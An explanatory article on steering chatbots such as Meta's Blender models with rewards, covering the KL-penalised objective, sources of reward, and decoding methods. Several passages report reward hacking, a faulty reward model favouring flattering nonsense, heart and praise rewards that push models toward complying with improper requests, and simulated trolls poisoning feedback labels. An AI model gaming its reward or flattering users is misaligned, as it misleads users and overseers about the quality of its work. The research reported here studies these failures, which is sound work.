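# Steering dialogue models toward conversational goals with rewards, and how well the steering holds on unfamiliar or hostile prompts

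## What does steering a chatbot with a reward mean?

An open-domain dialogue model is a language model trained to converse on any subject, with no fixed task to complete. Its makers usually want more than plausible talk; they may want it to keep to a topic, stay civil with a rude user, or persuade the other speaker to do something. One way to pursue such a goal is to steer the model with a reward. A designer picks the goal, gives each reply or conversation a score (the reward) for how well it serves that goal, and then changes the model's behaviour so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. The best documented example in open conversation is the Blender family of chatbots, which Facebook, later Meta, developed between 2020 and 2023. Much the same mathematics is now used to train commercial assistants.

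### Chat, tasks and imitation

Researchers have long divided dialogue systems into task-oriented and open-domain ones. A task-oriented system does a job such as booking a table or a plane ticket. In *I love your chain mail!* (2020), Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues describe that job as filling slots or passing on specified information, which covers a narrow range of language but makes success easy to define. An open-domain system has to cope with whatever comes up, which makes it harder to build, as *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022) notes in a study of one Blender model's weaknesses. It is also much harder to score, because small talk has no correct outcome to check for. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues point out that the usual automatic measures, which count the words a reply shares with a human one, have little or no correlation with what people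 think of the conversation.

So developers fell back on imitation. The model receives a context, meaning everything said so far, and has to predict the reply that a person actually gave, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where x is the context, yₜ the next token of the recorded reply and y₍<t₎ the tokens before it. The sum gets smaller as the model gives the recorded reply a higher probability. Nothing in it refers to what happened afterwards, whether the other speaker laughed, left or agreed to a deal. A reply that ruined a conversation counts for exactly as much as one that rescued it. The people in the data had aims, of course, but these reach the model only as habits of speech.

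A model trained only to imitate people can be poor at reaching a conversational goal. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on 5,808 human conversations in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls. The network wrote fluent English but bargained badly. It averaged 4.7 points out of 10 against people, who averaged 5.8, and the researchers found it too ready to compromise. Part of the reason is that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a counter-offer, so acceptance is often the likelier reply even when a counter-offer would earn more.

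### The Blender models

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) built the first Blender chatbot in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The models first learned to predict Reddit comments from the threads above them, using 1.5 billion examples. They then trained on four much smaller sets of conversations, which paid crowdworkers had written to show personality, empathy, knowledge of a topic, or a blend of the three.

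Both stages trained the models to imitate people, so how often they gave unsafe replies depended on whom they imitated. In a test with the 90-million-parameter version, an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe 18.5% of the human replies in a sample of Reddit threads and 17.8% of the Reddit-trained model's replies in the same threads. After training on conversations written by crowdworkers who had been told to avoid toxic language, the model's figure fell to 9.5%.

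Facebook AI conceded in *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) that mimicking average conversation need not produce the traits of the best conversationalists. The team partly made up for this with hand-set rules for decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into a reply. One rule set a minimum reply length to make the chatbot, Blender, less dull, a goal that imitation alone had not met. Evaluators preferred Blender's conversations to conversations between humans 49% of the time with this rule and 21% without it.

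BlenderBot 2 added web search and a long-term memory. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a far larger model, with 175 billion parameters, built on Meta's general language model OPT-175B. Meta trained it further on question answering, small talk, recovering from offensive remarks and several task-oriented datasets, so the division between the two camps was becoming less clear. A single network decides whether to search the web, writes the query, picks out a useful passage, consults its memory and then composes a reply. Meta put the system on a public website for adults in the United States, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside the messages.

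In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used those conversations to train BlenderBot 3x. They had more than 353,000 conversations and over 155,000 pieces of user feedback to draw on. They trained a reward model, a separate network that scores replies, and used it to label the chatbot's past replies as good or bad. They then trained the chatbot further to make the good replies more probable and the bad ones less so. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new model's replies good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. That comparison included only contexts judged safe, so it doesn't show how the model behaves with hostile users.

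All of these models are now old and weak beside current assistants. Outside researchers studied them so much because they could get access to them. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) left out Meena, Google's rival system, because it was not available for public testing. The researchers instead ran the 2.7-billion-parameter Blender on their own computer and waited about thirty seconds for each reply. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), a study of how users respond when a chatbot discloses things about itself, adapted the same model and filtered its output to suit the experiment. Open weights matter even more to anyone who wants to add a reward, since most methods need the probabilities behind a reply or the parameters themselves, and a chat window provides neither. Meta let anyone download the 3- and 30-billion-parameter versions of BlenderBot 3, but gave the full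 model only to researchers who applied. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues mainly released data: the conversations, the feedback and the crowdworkers' annotations.

### Three kinds of goal

Goals in conversation differ in how long one has to wait before the score is known, and in who decides it.

Some goals concern a property of the chatbot's reply. See and colleagues wanted to control how often a chatbot asks questions, because asking none seems self-centred and asking too many seems nosy. For part of their work, they counted a reply as a question if it contained a question mark. A score like that doesn't depend on how the other speaker responds, so one can compute it as soon as the reply is finished.

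Other goals concern what the partner does next. Prabhumoye and colleagues studied such goals in LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game in which characters talk, pick things up and make gestures. Their agent could only speak, and it had to get its partner to perform a chosen action, such as smiling or putting on chain mail. It received a reward of 1 if the partner did so and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, it had one turn to succeed. The reward depends on the partner as well as the reply, since the same sentence might work on a knight and fail on a priest. Training the agent therefore requires either real partners or a model of them. Prabhumoye and colleagues used a model trained to imitate human players.

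A reward can also be based on the outcome of the whole conversation. In Lewis and colleagues' bargaining game, each player has a private list of the items' values, which total 10 points, and scores the value of the items they get. If the two players report different deals, both score zero. The score comes only at the end, so the training method has to determine which of the many remarks contributed to it.

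### The objective

Whatever the goal, the usual way of steering toward it is to maximise one expression. Call the dialogue model before any reward the base model, and write π₀(y|x) for the probability it gives to reply y in context x. Write π(y|x) for the steered model, or policy, and R(x,y) for the reward. The policy should maximise

expected R(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over replies drawn from the policy, and it is zero only when the two match. The number β sets how strongly moving away is penalized. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to work on optimal control in the mid-2000s, and by 2019 researchers had applied it to dialogue.

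The expression has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β).

To get the optimal policy π*, one multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that this policy is optimal. Let Z be the sum of π₀ · exp(R/β) over all replies, which is the divisor in the rescaling. Substituting the definition of KL into the objective and collecting terms gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π. The KL in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

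Suppose a user mentions that she has just come back from Lisbon, and the designer wants the chatbot to get her to say more. To keep the example small, assume the base model can give only three replies.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Steered, β = 1 | Steered, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds fun." | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| "How long were you there?" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
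| "What did you like best about Lisbon?" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the factors are 1, e ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. The products are 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares the factors, so the reply that the base model gives one time in ten comes up about two times in three. Adding five points to every reply's reward changes nothing, because only differences in reward matter. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a reward of 2 can't be interpreted without knowing β.

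Average reward rises from 0.5 in the base model to 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.59 at β = 0.5, while the KL divergence goes from 0 to 0.30 and then 1.06. The gain over the base model is nearly twice as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 1, but the KL divergence is three and a half times as large. Large models seem to behave similarly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite an experiment in which reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, though they say their theory does not yet explain this.

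If β is zero, only the reward counts, and the best policy gives the Lisbon question every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that mistakes in the reward don't cause it. Even a perfect reward would leave a chatbot with one reply per context, or a few tied ones, and earlier experiments in dialogue and other kinds of text generation had indeed produced less fluent and less varied output. With the penalty at β = 1, always giving the third reply scores −0.30 (a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30), which is worse than the untouched base model's score of 0.5.

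Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior belief about what a good reply looks like and the reward is the evidence that updates it. They also argue that reinforcement learning, or learning to raise a reward by trial and error, is the wrong framework for this task. Their Bayesian reading is useful even without accepting that claim, because it separates choosing a target, π*, from reaching it. Developers can retrain the model until its probabilities approach π*, or leave its parameters unchanged and adjust its word choices during decoding. With either method, steering can fail because the reward describes the wrong target or because the method never gets close to the right one.

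The formula also assumes that R is known. This is no problem when the reward depends only on question marks, which can be counted in the reply. When the reward depends on a partner's next move or the result of a negotiation, R(x,y) must be the expected reward after saying y, which depends on how the partner will react and what the policy will say later. That expected reward has to be estimated, and the exponential magnifies any errors in the estimate.

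### The same objective in current assistants

Developers of current assistants use this expression in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the standard three stages. Developers first train a general language model to imitate human demonstrations. Annotators then compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Finally, developers train the assistant to raise that score minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, a frozen copy, usually of the model from the first stage. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) connects this kind of training with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and likens the KL penalty to an elastic band.

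According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model usually scores the reply once, at the end, while the training program applies the penalty at each token, as β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names PPO and GRPO as two main algorithms for the optimisation. GRPO is often simpler, partly because PPO typically trains an extra network, the critic, alongside the policy.

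The reward doesn't have to come from human preferences. In mathematics or programming, a program can check the answer, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that the objective and its solution stay the same when the reward comes from such a check. The main differences from the Blender years are the scale and the range of goals. The mathematics is the same as in the Lisbon example and has the same weak points.

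### Two kinds of distribution shift

A trained model is reliable, if at all, on inputs that resemble its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between that data and the inputs the model receives in use. It is a problem for steering in two ways.

A chatbot may receive inputs unlike its training data. Crowdworkers follow instructions and talk about hobbies, while members of the public choose their own subjects and some try to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason for training on real users' conversations, and warn that safety learned from crowdworkers alone may not hold up. Even a moderate change in the type of conversation makes a difference. The small Blender model had been trained on Reddit, yet it gave unsafe replies 9.5% of the time in Reddit threads and only 1.6% of the time when continuing crowdworkers' conversations.

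Steering can also make the replies unlike the training data, because it is meant to make the model say things it would otherwise have said less often. If the steering is strong enough, the output stops being language. When See and colleagues gave rare words a moderate bonus during decoding, the chatbot's answers became more specific, but a large bonus made it produce a string of unrelated fragments. When it was pushed strongly toward asking questions, it produced "What???????". Lewis and colleagues found that when two negotiating models learned from each other, both drifted away from human language, so they kept one of them fixed.

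Odd replies also matter because the reward model has probably never seen anything like them, so its scores for them may be wrong. Suppose the Lisbon chatbot has a fourth reply, a piece of flattering nonsense with a base probability of one in a thousand, and a faulty reward model scores it 8. At β = 1 that reply gets about 58% of the probability and the Lisbon question gets about 14%. At β = 2 the nonsense falls to about 4%, but the Lisbon question rises only to about 19%, well short of the 34% it had at β = 1 without the faulty reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a way of keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) says one of the penalty's purposes is to prevent reward hacking, meaning high scores won without serving the goal. This justification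 differs from Korbak and colleagues' point about variety and is more fragile, because it works only if the errors lie far enough from the base model for the penalty to outweigh them.

The two shifts can also combine. When developers steer by retraining, they average both the reward and the penalty over a fixed collection of training prompts, so the penalty applies only to those prompts. On other kinds of prompts, nothing in the objective directly limits how far the steered model moves from the base model, or in which direction.

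## Where does the reward come from?

The objective in the last section takes the reward as given. A program can compute some rewards, such as the number of question marks in a reply. For most goals, though, someone has to label examples of good and bad replies and then train a model to predict those labels for new replies, so whoever supplies the labels largely decides what the chatbot will be steered toward.

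### Classifiers for one property

The simplest trained reward is an attribute classifier, a network that estimates whether a text has some property, such as toxicity or a cheerful tone. Developers can train one on any labelled texts before their own chatbot has had any conversations, but those texts may differ from the messages it later has to classify, a problem called distribution shift. BlenderBot 3 had a safety classifier that replaced unsafe replies with a canned one. Xu and colleagues measured its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches with the share of the messages it flags that are actually unsafe, and is 100 for a perfect classifier. It scored between 80 and 94 on four public datasets but only 51 on messages from the live website. The comparison is a little unfair, because the classifier had already been filtering the website, so the unsafe replies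 left in the data were the ones it had missed. A new version, also trained on labelled messages from the website, scored 98 there, but on one set of deliberately tricky messages the score fell from 86 to 79.

Even a perfect safety classifier would miss most bad replies. Crowdworkers judged 16.9% of BlenderBot 3's messages on its website to be bad, but only 1.1% to be inappropriate. Most of the other bad messages made no sense, were off topic or ignored what the user had just said.

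### Thumbs and hearts

Users know what they wanted from a reply, so their reactions are an obvious source of reward, but they rarely react. Although about 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs up or down at some point, they liked only 2.3% of its messages and disliked 2.2%.

Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate samples of these messages. The crowdworkers rated 89.7% of the liked messages as good, but also 82.5% of those with no reaction, so a like adds fairly little information. A dislike is more informative, but how much more depends on the reason the user picked. Crowdworkers still rated as good 38.4% of the messages that users had marked off topic, 53.2% of those marked nonsensical and 70.5% of those disliked for some "other" reason. It isn't obvious who was right in these cases, since a crowdworker judging whether a reply is off topic has to guess what the user wanted to talk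 about.

Meta later tried the same idea on a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to estimate how likely a reply from the Meta AI assistant was to receive a heart emoji from the user. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share with hearts to 10% in their training set of a million examples. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests.

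That result is impressive, but it concerns averages, and Han and colleagues had not trained any of those ten versions directly to win hearts. It doesn't measure how well the reward model ranks two replies to the same message, which steering requires. In a later live test, they did train on the heart score, with weights of 0.3 for hearts, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The rate of hearts rose by 28%, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and there were signs of reward exploitation.

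Hearts also measure something narrower than satisfaction. They cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bond with the assistant, and they often serve as a warm goodbye. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones, so the reward model sometimes penalized refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

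### Users who mislead

Some users give false feedback on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated six types of misleading user. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each imaginary user. Half the users were honest and half gave misleading labels. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on messages with correct labels.

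Their user-based cleaning splits the training data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and predicts the labels in the part left out. This repeats until every message has a prediction. The program then calculates how often each user's labels differ from the predictions, and discards everything from users above a threshold. A user whose labels are nearly all odd is probably careless or malicious, though anyone can make one odd judgement. A gentler version discards everything from the worst users, but for everyone else discards only the individual labels that differ from the predictions.

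The table gives the classifier's error rate under each method. The last column gives the error rate if one could remove exactly the false labels.

| Misleading user | Behaviour | No cleaning | Drop single labels | Drop whole users | Drop both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll | Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master troll | Does the same with hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
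| Lazy troll | Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe troll | Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight troll | Writes only subtle unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

When all users were honest, the error rate was 4%, and each cleaning method raised it by a percentage point or two because it discarded some good labels.

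Ju and colleagues conclude that cleaning works best when it takes the user into account. Dropping whole users was never better than dropping single labels, because most misleading users also supply some correct labels, which are then lost. Combining the two approaches worked well. Nothing worked against gaslight trolls, and all three methods in the table made the classifier worse. The researchers think part of the reason is that the data contain no correctly labelled examples of such subtle messages, which they consider realistic, so the classifier cannot learn what is wrong with them.

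It is less clear how much deliberately false feedback real chatbots receive. Ju and colleagues also tested user-based scoring on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's website. It did better than scoring each message separately, but the task was to find bad messages, not false ratings. Xu and colleagues found that much of the feedback looked sincere even in hostile conversations. In those conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the messages that users had liked, compared with 76.6% of the messages that got no reaction.

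### Paid annotation and BlenderBot 3x

Developers can also pay people to rate every reply and say what went wrong. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers talk to search-equipped chatbots and comment on every turn, over more than 14,000 conversations. In one of their examples, a user asks what is happening in F1 and the chatbot explains that F1 is a metric for classification. A rating of "bad" doesn't show whether the fault lay in the search query, the use of the results or the final sentence, so the researchers asked the workers to identify the faulty step and suggest a correction. This improved the chatbots more than feedback on the final reply alone. One drawback is that the crowdworkers chose their tasks from a list, and someone with no real interest in the answer may not notice that it is useless.

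For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues combined feedback from users and paid crowdworkers. Users gave 94,428 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Crowdworkers rated 22,928 messages, usually with three people rating each message and the majority deciding. The team trained a network with 400 million parameters to predict whether a message was good or bad.

| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
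|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' thumbs, unreliable users removed | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid ratings | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid ratings and cleaned thumbs | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Paid ratings, thumbs and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

The cleaning method, which removes some users entirely, had produced only modest gains in Ju and colleagues' simulations. Here it produced a gain of 1.3 points.

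Each paid rating was far more useful than a thumb. Training on 1,931 paid ratings gave 82.5% accuracy on the validation data, higher than training on the roughly 79,000 thumbs alone. Adding the thumbs to those 1,931 ratings raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but adding them to ten times as many paid ratings raised it by only 0.1.

However, some of this advantage comes from the test. Crowdworkers supplied the correct answers, which favored a model trained on paid ratings from the same sort of people over one trained on thumbs. The test also included only messages on which all three annotators agreed. Accuracy is probably lower on the many messages in real conversations that people would disagree about.

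The 98.2% describes performance on familiar material, because the messages in the safety test came from a crowdsourced collection that was also among the added training datasets. Adding the safety datasets also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the broader question of whether a reply was good. Xu and colleagues still used this version as their standard reward model. A network with 3 billion parameters did slightly better, at 87.8% on reply quality and 98.9% on safety, but they decided that the gain didn't justify the slower predictions.

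A reward model can rate the roughly 95% of messages to which no user reacted. Xu and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, measuring how many words its replies shared with replies written by experts. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lowered the score from 16.5 to 15.2. When a reward model trained on those ratings labelled all the chatbot's messages, the score rose to 16.8, and with the standard reward model it reached 17.5. Word overlap is a poor guide to what people like, so these figures are only suggestive. After the first round of training the full-size chatbot, the team noticed that the reward model failed to detect repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so they added hand-written rules to catch them.

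### The user's next message

Users who don't rate a chatbot's messages still react to them, if only by leaving. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot's website to test whether these reactions could replace ratings. A program labelled each chatbot message good or bad according to what the user did next. For example, it might label a message good if the user's answer had at least 20 words. A classifier then learned to predict the label from the conversation up to and including the chatbot's message. To apply the reward, the researchers had a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot generate 20 candidate replies and kept the one the classifier scored highest.

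Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the ordinary chatbot's. The table shows how often they preferred the chosen reply minus how often they preferred the ordinary chatbot's. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judged whether the replies were controversial or unfriendly. Its answers to such questions matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| Signal rewarded | Classifier accuracy | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
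|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | 67.8% | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | 76.1% | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 5 words or more | 62.4% | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Same, and not negative | 60.3% | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Same, and positive | 67.0% | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Same, and joyful | 67.5% | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

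Guessing would be 50% accurate, so some of these classifiers were barely informative. Even so, rewarding the chatbot for drawing long or joyful answers clearly improved its replies, while the result for answers that were merely not negative was borderline. Rewarding it for getting any answer at all also made it more controversial, perhaps because people find it hard to leave a provocation unanswered, whereas rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies. Several signals also made it ask many more questions. With the "not negative" signal, 60% of its replies sought information, up from 32.5%, and more of the questions were off topic.

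The rise in unfriendliness could be chance, because each percentage is based on about 200 replies and going from 9.0% to 12.5% means seven more unfriendly replies. The fall in controversial replies from 17.0% to 8.5% is harder to attribute to chance. The version people liked most, the one rewarded for long answers, had one of the two highest rates of unfriendliness, so people can prefer a version overall even if it has an unwanted trait. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give a parallel from social media, where promoting posts expected to get many likes has very different effects from promoting posts expected to get long comments. Pang and colleagues didn't put their new versions back on the website, so nobody knows whether users would write longer or happier answers to them.

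Users of current assistants often complain explicitly in their next message, which provides far more feedback than thumbs or hearts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages were attempts to get a better answer by adding detail or criticism, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, the share of such attempts rose to 83%.

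Praise is rare and a somewhat unreliable sign of a good reply. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS, and found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. When they read the requests, they saw that users tended to praise the assistant for going along with improper ones, and that some users in LMSYS used praise to coax it into harmful tasks. A reward that favoured praised replies would therefore favour compliance, much as Meta's heart score penalized refusals.

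### Rewards beyond a single reply

All these rewards score one reply, although some goals concern the whole conversation. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send and how many words those messages would contain. Their best accuracies were 58.7% and 59.5%, too low to be useful, and they dropped both signals. Han and colleagues likewise found it much harder to model whether users come back to the assistant than to model hearts. These difficulties are unsurprising, because conversations on BlenderBot 3's website averaged about 23 messages, and any one reply has only a small influence on when the user gets bored or has to leave. A reward for the whole conversation may be closer to the real goal, but it is a much noisier label for each reply.

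Jin and colleagues took a more modest step. Their reward still scores one reply at a time, but the reward model also receives a written summary of the user's past conversations, which they call a persona. For each request, the assistant produces 64 candidate replies, the reward model scores them for that user, and the assistant learns to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 49.9% preferred expansive answers and 36.0% concise ones, so a single reward that followed the more common preference would give more than a third of users the opposite of what they want. They report that their assistant was better at personalization and at following instructions than one trained with a reward that ignored the user. However, the method doesn't measure whether the current conversation ended well.

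### Language models as judges

The cheapest source of labels is another language model. A developer describes a good reply, perhaps with examples, and asks the model to choose between two candidates. Pang and colleagues had hoped to evaluate their chatbots this way. They compared 200 of GPT-3.5's verdicts with their own careful ones. The options were the first reply, the second reply or a tie. GPT-3.5 matched their verdicts 64.5% of the time and picked the opposite winner 14% of the time. Crowdworkers matched them 86% of the time and picked the opposite winner 6.5% of the time.

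Much of the disagreement was over ties. The researchers called 31.5% of the pairs ties, and GPT-3.5 picked a winner in more than half of those. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one 78% of the time. Averaged over many comparisons, GPT-3.5's judgments broadly matched the crowdworkers' on which signals had helped. A judge this reliable can be good enough to compare two chatbots but not to train one, because training uses its verdict on each pair of replies.

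Agreement also depends heavily on the question. GPT-3.5 did well when asked whether a reply was unfriendly. Liu and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, to find every user message that contained feedback on the previous reply. Judged against their own labels, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found just 36% of all the messages that did. Jin and colleagues used the larger GPT-4o, so their counts may be more accurate, but the task is harder than it looks. Both judges checked here are several generations old, and their error rates may not match those of current models.

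Even a better judge may lack information about what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues took replies that users had complained about and had a stronger language model write two replacements, one in response to the complaint and one from scratch. A reward model then compared the two. It scored the reply that addressed the complaint higher in 48% of comparisons when it was given both the original request and the complaint, but in only 19% when it was given the request alone.

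## How does a reward steer replies as they are generated?

Developers can use a reward to steer a chatbot without retraining it. During decoding, while it chooses the words of a reply, a program can aim for the exact solution described in the first section. This suits people who can't afford to retrain a large model or who want to change the goal from one conversation to the next, but every reply takes more computation.

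### Sampling several replies and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest method. The base model writes n replies to the same message, a reward model scores them, and the program sends the one with the highest score. Pang and colleagues steered BlenderBot this way with n = 20.

The Lisbon chatbot from the first section has three possible replies, with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With n = 4, the chatbot returns the third reply whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of the time. It returns the first only if all four samples are that reply, which happens 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. It returns the second the remaining 53% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.21.

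There is no β here, but n does a similar job. Whatever the reward, the KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed

log n − (n−1)/n,

which is 0.64 for n = 4. To see why, suppose there are very many possible replies and no two have the same reward. For a given reply, let u be the probability that a fresh sample from the base model scores lower. The reply wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, and it could be any of the n samples, so the method multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning replies, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, and that gives the formula. Ties weaken the selection, so with ties the formula is only an upper limit. In the Lisbon example the divergence is 0.52.

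At that same divergence, the exact solution would have an average reward of about 1.26, so best-of-4 loses very little here. Stronger steering takes much more computation, because the limit rises only to 2.05 for n = 20 and 3.17 for n = 64, while the computation grows in proportion to n.

Since u is at most 1, best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. This gives some protection against errors in the reward. The flattering nonsense from the first section has a base probability of one in a thousand. The exact solution at β = 1 would send it 58% of the time, and best-of-4 only 0.4% of the time. The same limit applies to excellent replies. If the base model produces such a reply once in a thousand tries, 64 samples will include one only 6% of the time.

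### Reweighting each token

To produce replies that the base model rarely gives, a program has to influence the choice of words as the model writes. This requires a prefix scorer, a model that predicts the finished reply's reward from an unfinished reply. At each step, the program adds a candidate token to the text so far, runs the scorer on the result, and adjusts the token's probability based on the predicted reward.

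Suppose the goal is for the reply to contain a question, so each reply either succeeds or fails, and suppose the first token can only be one of three.

| First token | Base probability | Predicted success | Product | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| "What" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| "I" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.33, which is the predicted chance of success if the base model writes the whole reply. Dividing each product by 0.33 gives the last column. This adjustment raises the predicted chance of success to 0.62 if the base model writes the rest of the reply. The program then repeats the procedure for each later token.

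With a perfect scorer, the steered chatbot would write exactly as the base model does in its successful replies. Each step multiplies a token's probability by the predicted chance of success after that token, divided by the predicted chance before it. Over a whole reply, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the base model's probability for the reply, times the chance that the finished reply succeeds, divided by the chance of success at the outset. In practice, errors come from the scorer and from considering only a few candidate tokens to save time.

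FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, uses this method. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two later methods that handle graded rewards as well as success and failure. Reward-augmented decoding, by Deng and Raffel, uses squared error to train a scorer to reproduce a reward model's judgements of finished text. Controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, is similar but trains the scorer on replies written by the base model itself, so each new base model needs a new scorer.

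With graded rewards, controlled decoding multiplies a token's probability by the exponential of the predicted reward, which only approximates the exact solution in the first section. Suppose one opening leads half the time to a reward of 2 and half the time to 0, while another always leads to a reward of 1. Both have a predicted reward of 1, so at β = 1 both get a factor of e ≈ 2.72. The exact solution averages the exponentials of the rewards instead, which gives the first opening a larger factor of (7.39 + 1)/2 ≈ 4.19. The factor is larger because later steering can make the reward of 2 more likely.

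### Building the scorer into the chatbot

A separate prefix scorer is slow because it has to run on every candidate token at every step. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *DIRECTOR* by building the scorer into the dialogue model. They started from a Blender model with 400 million parameters.

Their model, Director, has one shared network with two output layers. The first gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, as in any language model. The second separately estimates, for each token, the probability that the text will still be acceptable if that token comes next. Both layers cover the whole vocabulary, so one pass through the network scores every candidate. To choose a token, the program multiplies the first probability by the second raised to a power γ, then rescales so the results sum to 1. With γ = 0, only the language model's probabilities count.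 A developer can later give the second layer more weight by raising γ, without retraining the model.

Director trains on alternating batches of ordinary conversations and texts labelled good or bad. At each position in a labelled text, the label applies only to the output for the token that came next, leaving thousands of other outputs unlabelled. In experiments, pushing those outputs gently toward 0.5, meaning "don't know", usually helped.

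In the safety test, the chatbots replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. In the contradiction test, they continued conversations in which a speaker could easily contradict themselves. Automatic classifiers scored the replies. The reranker in the table chose the best of several finished candidates from the base model, and PACER combined a faster variant of FUDGE with this reranking.

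| Method | Safe replies | Seconds per reply | Free of contradiction | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.7% | 0.23 | 77.0% | 0.20 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.25 | 87.0% | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 | 88.0% | 7.35 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.73 | 91.5% | 7.56 |
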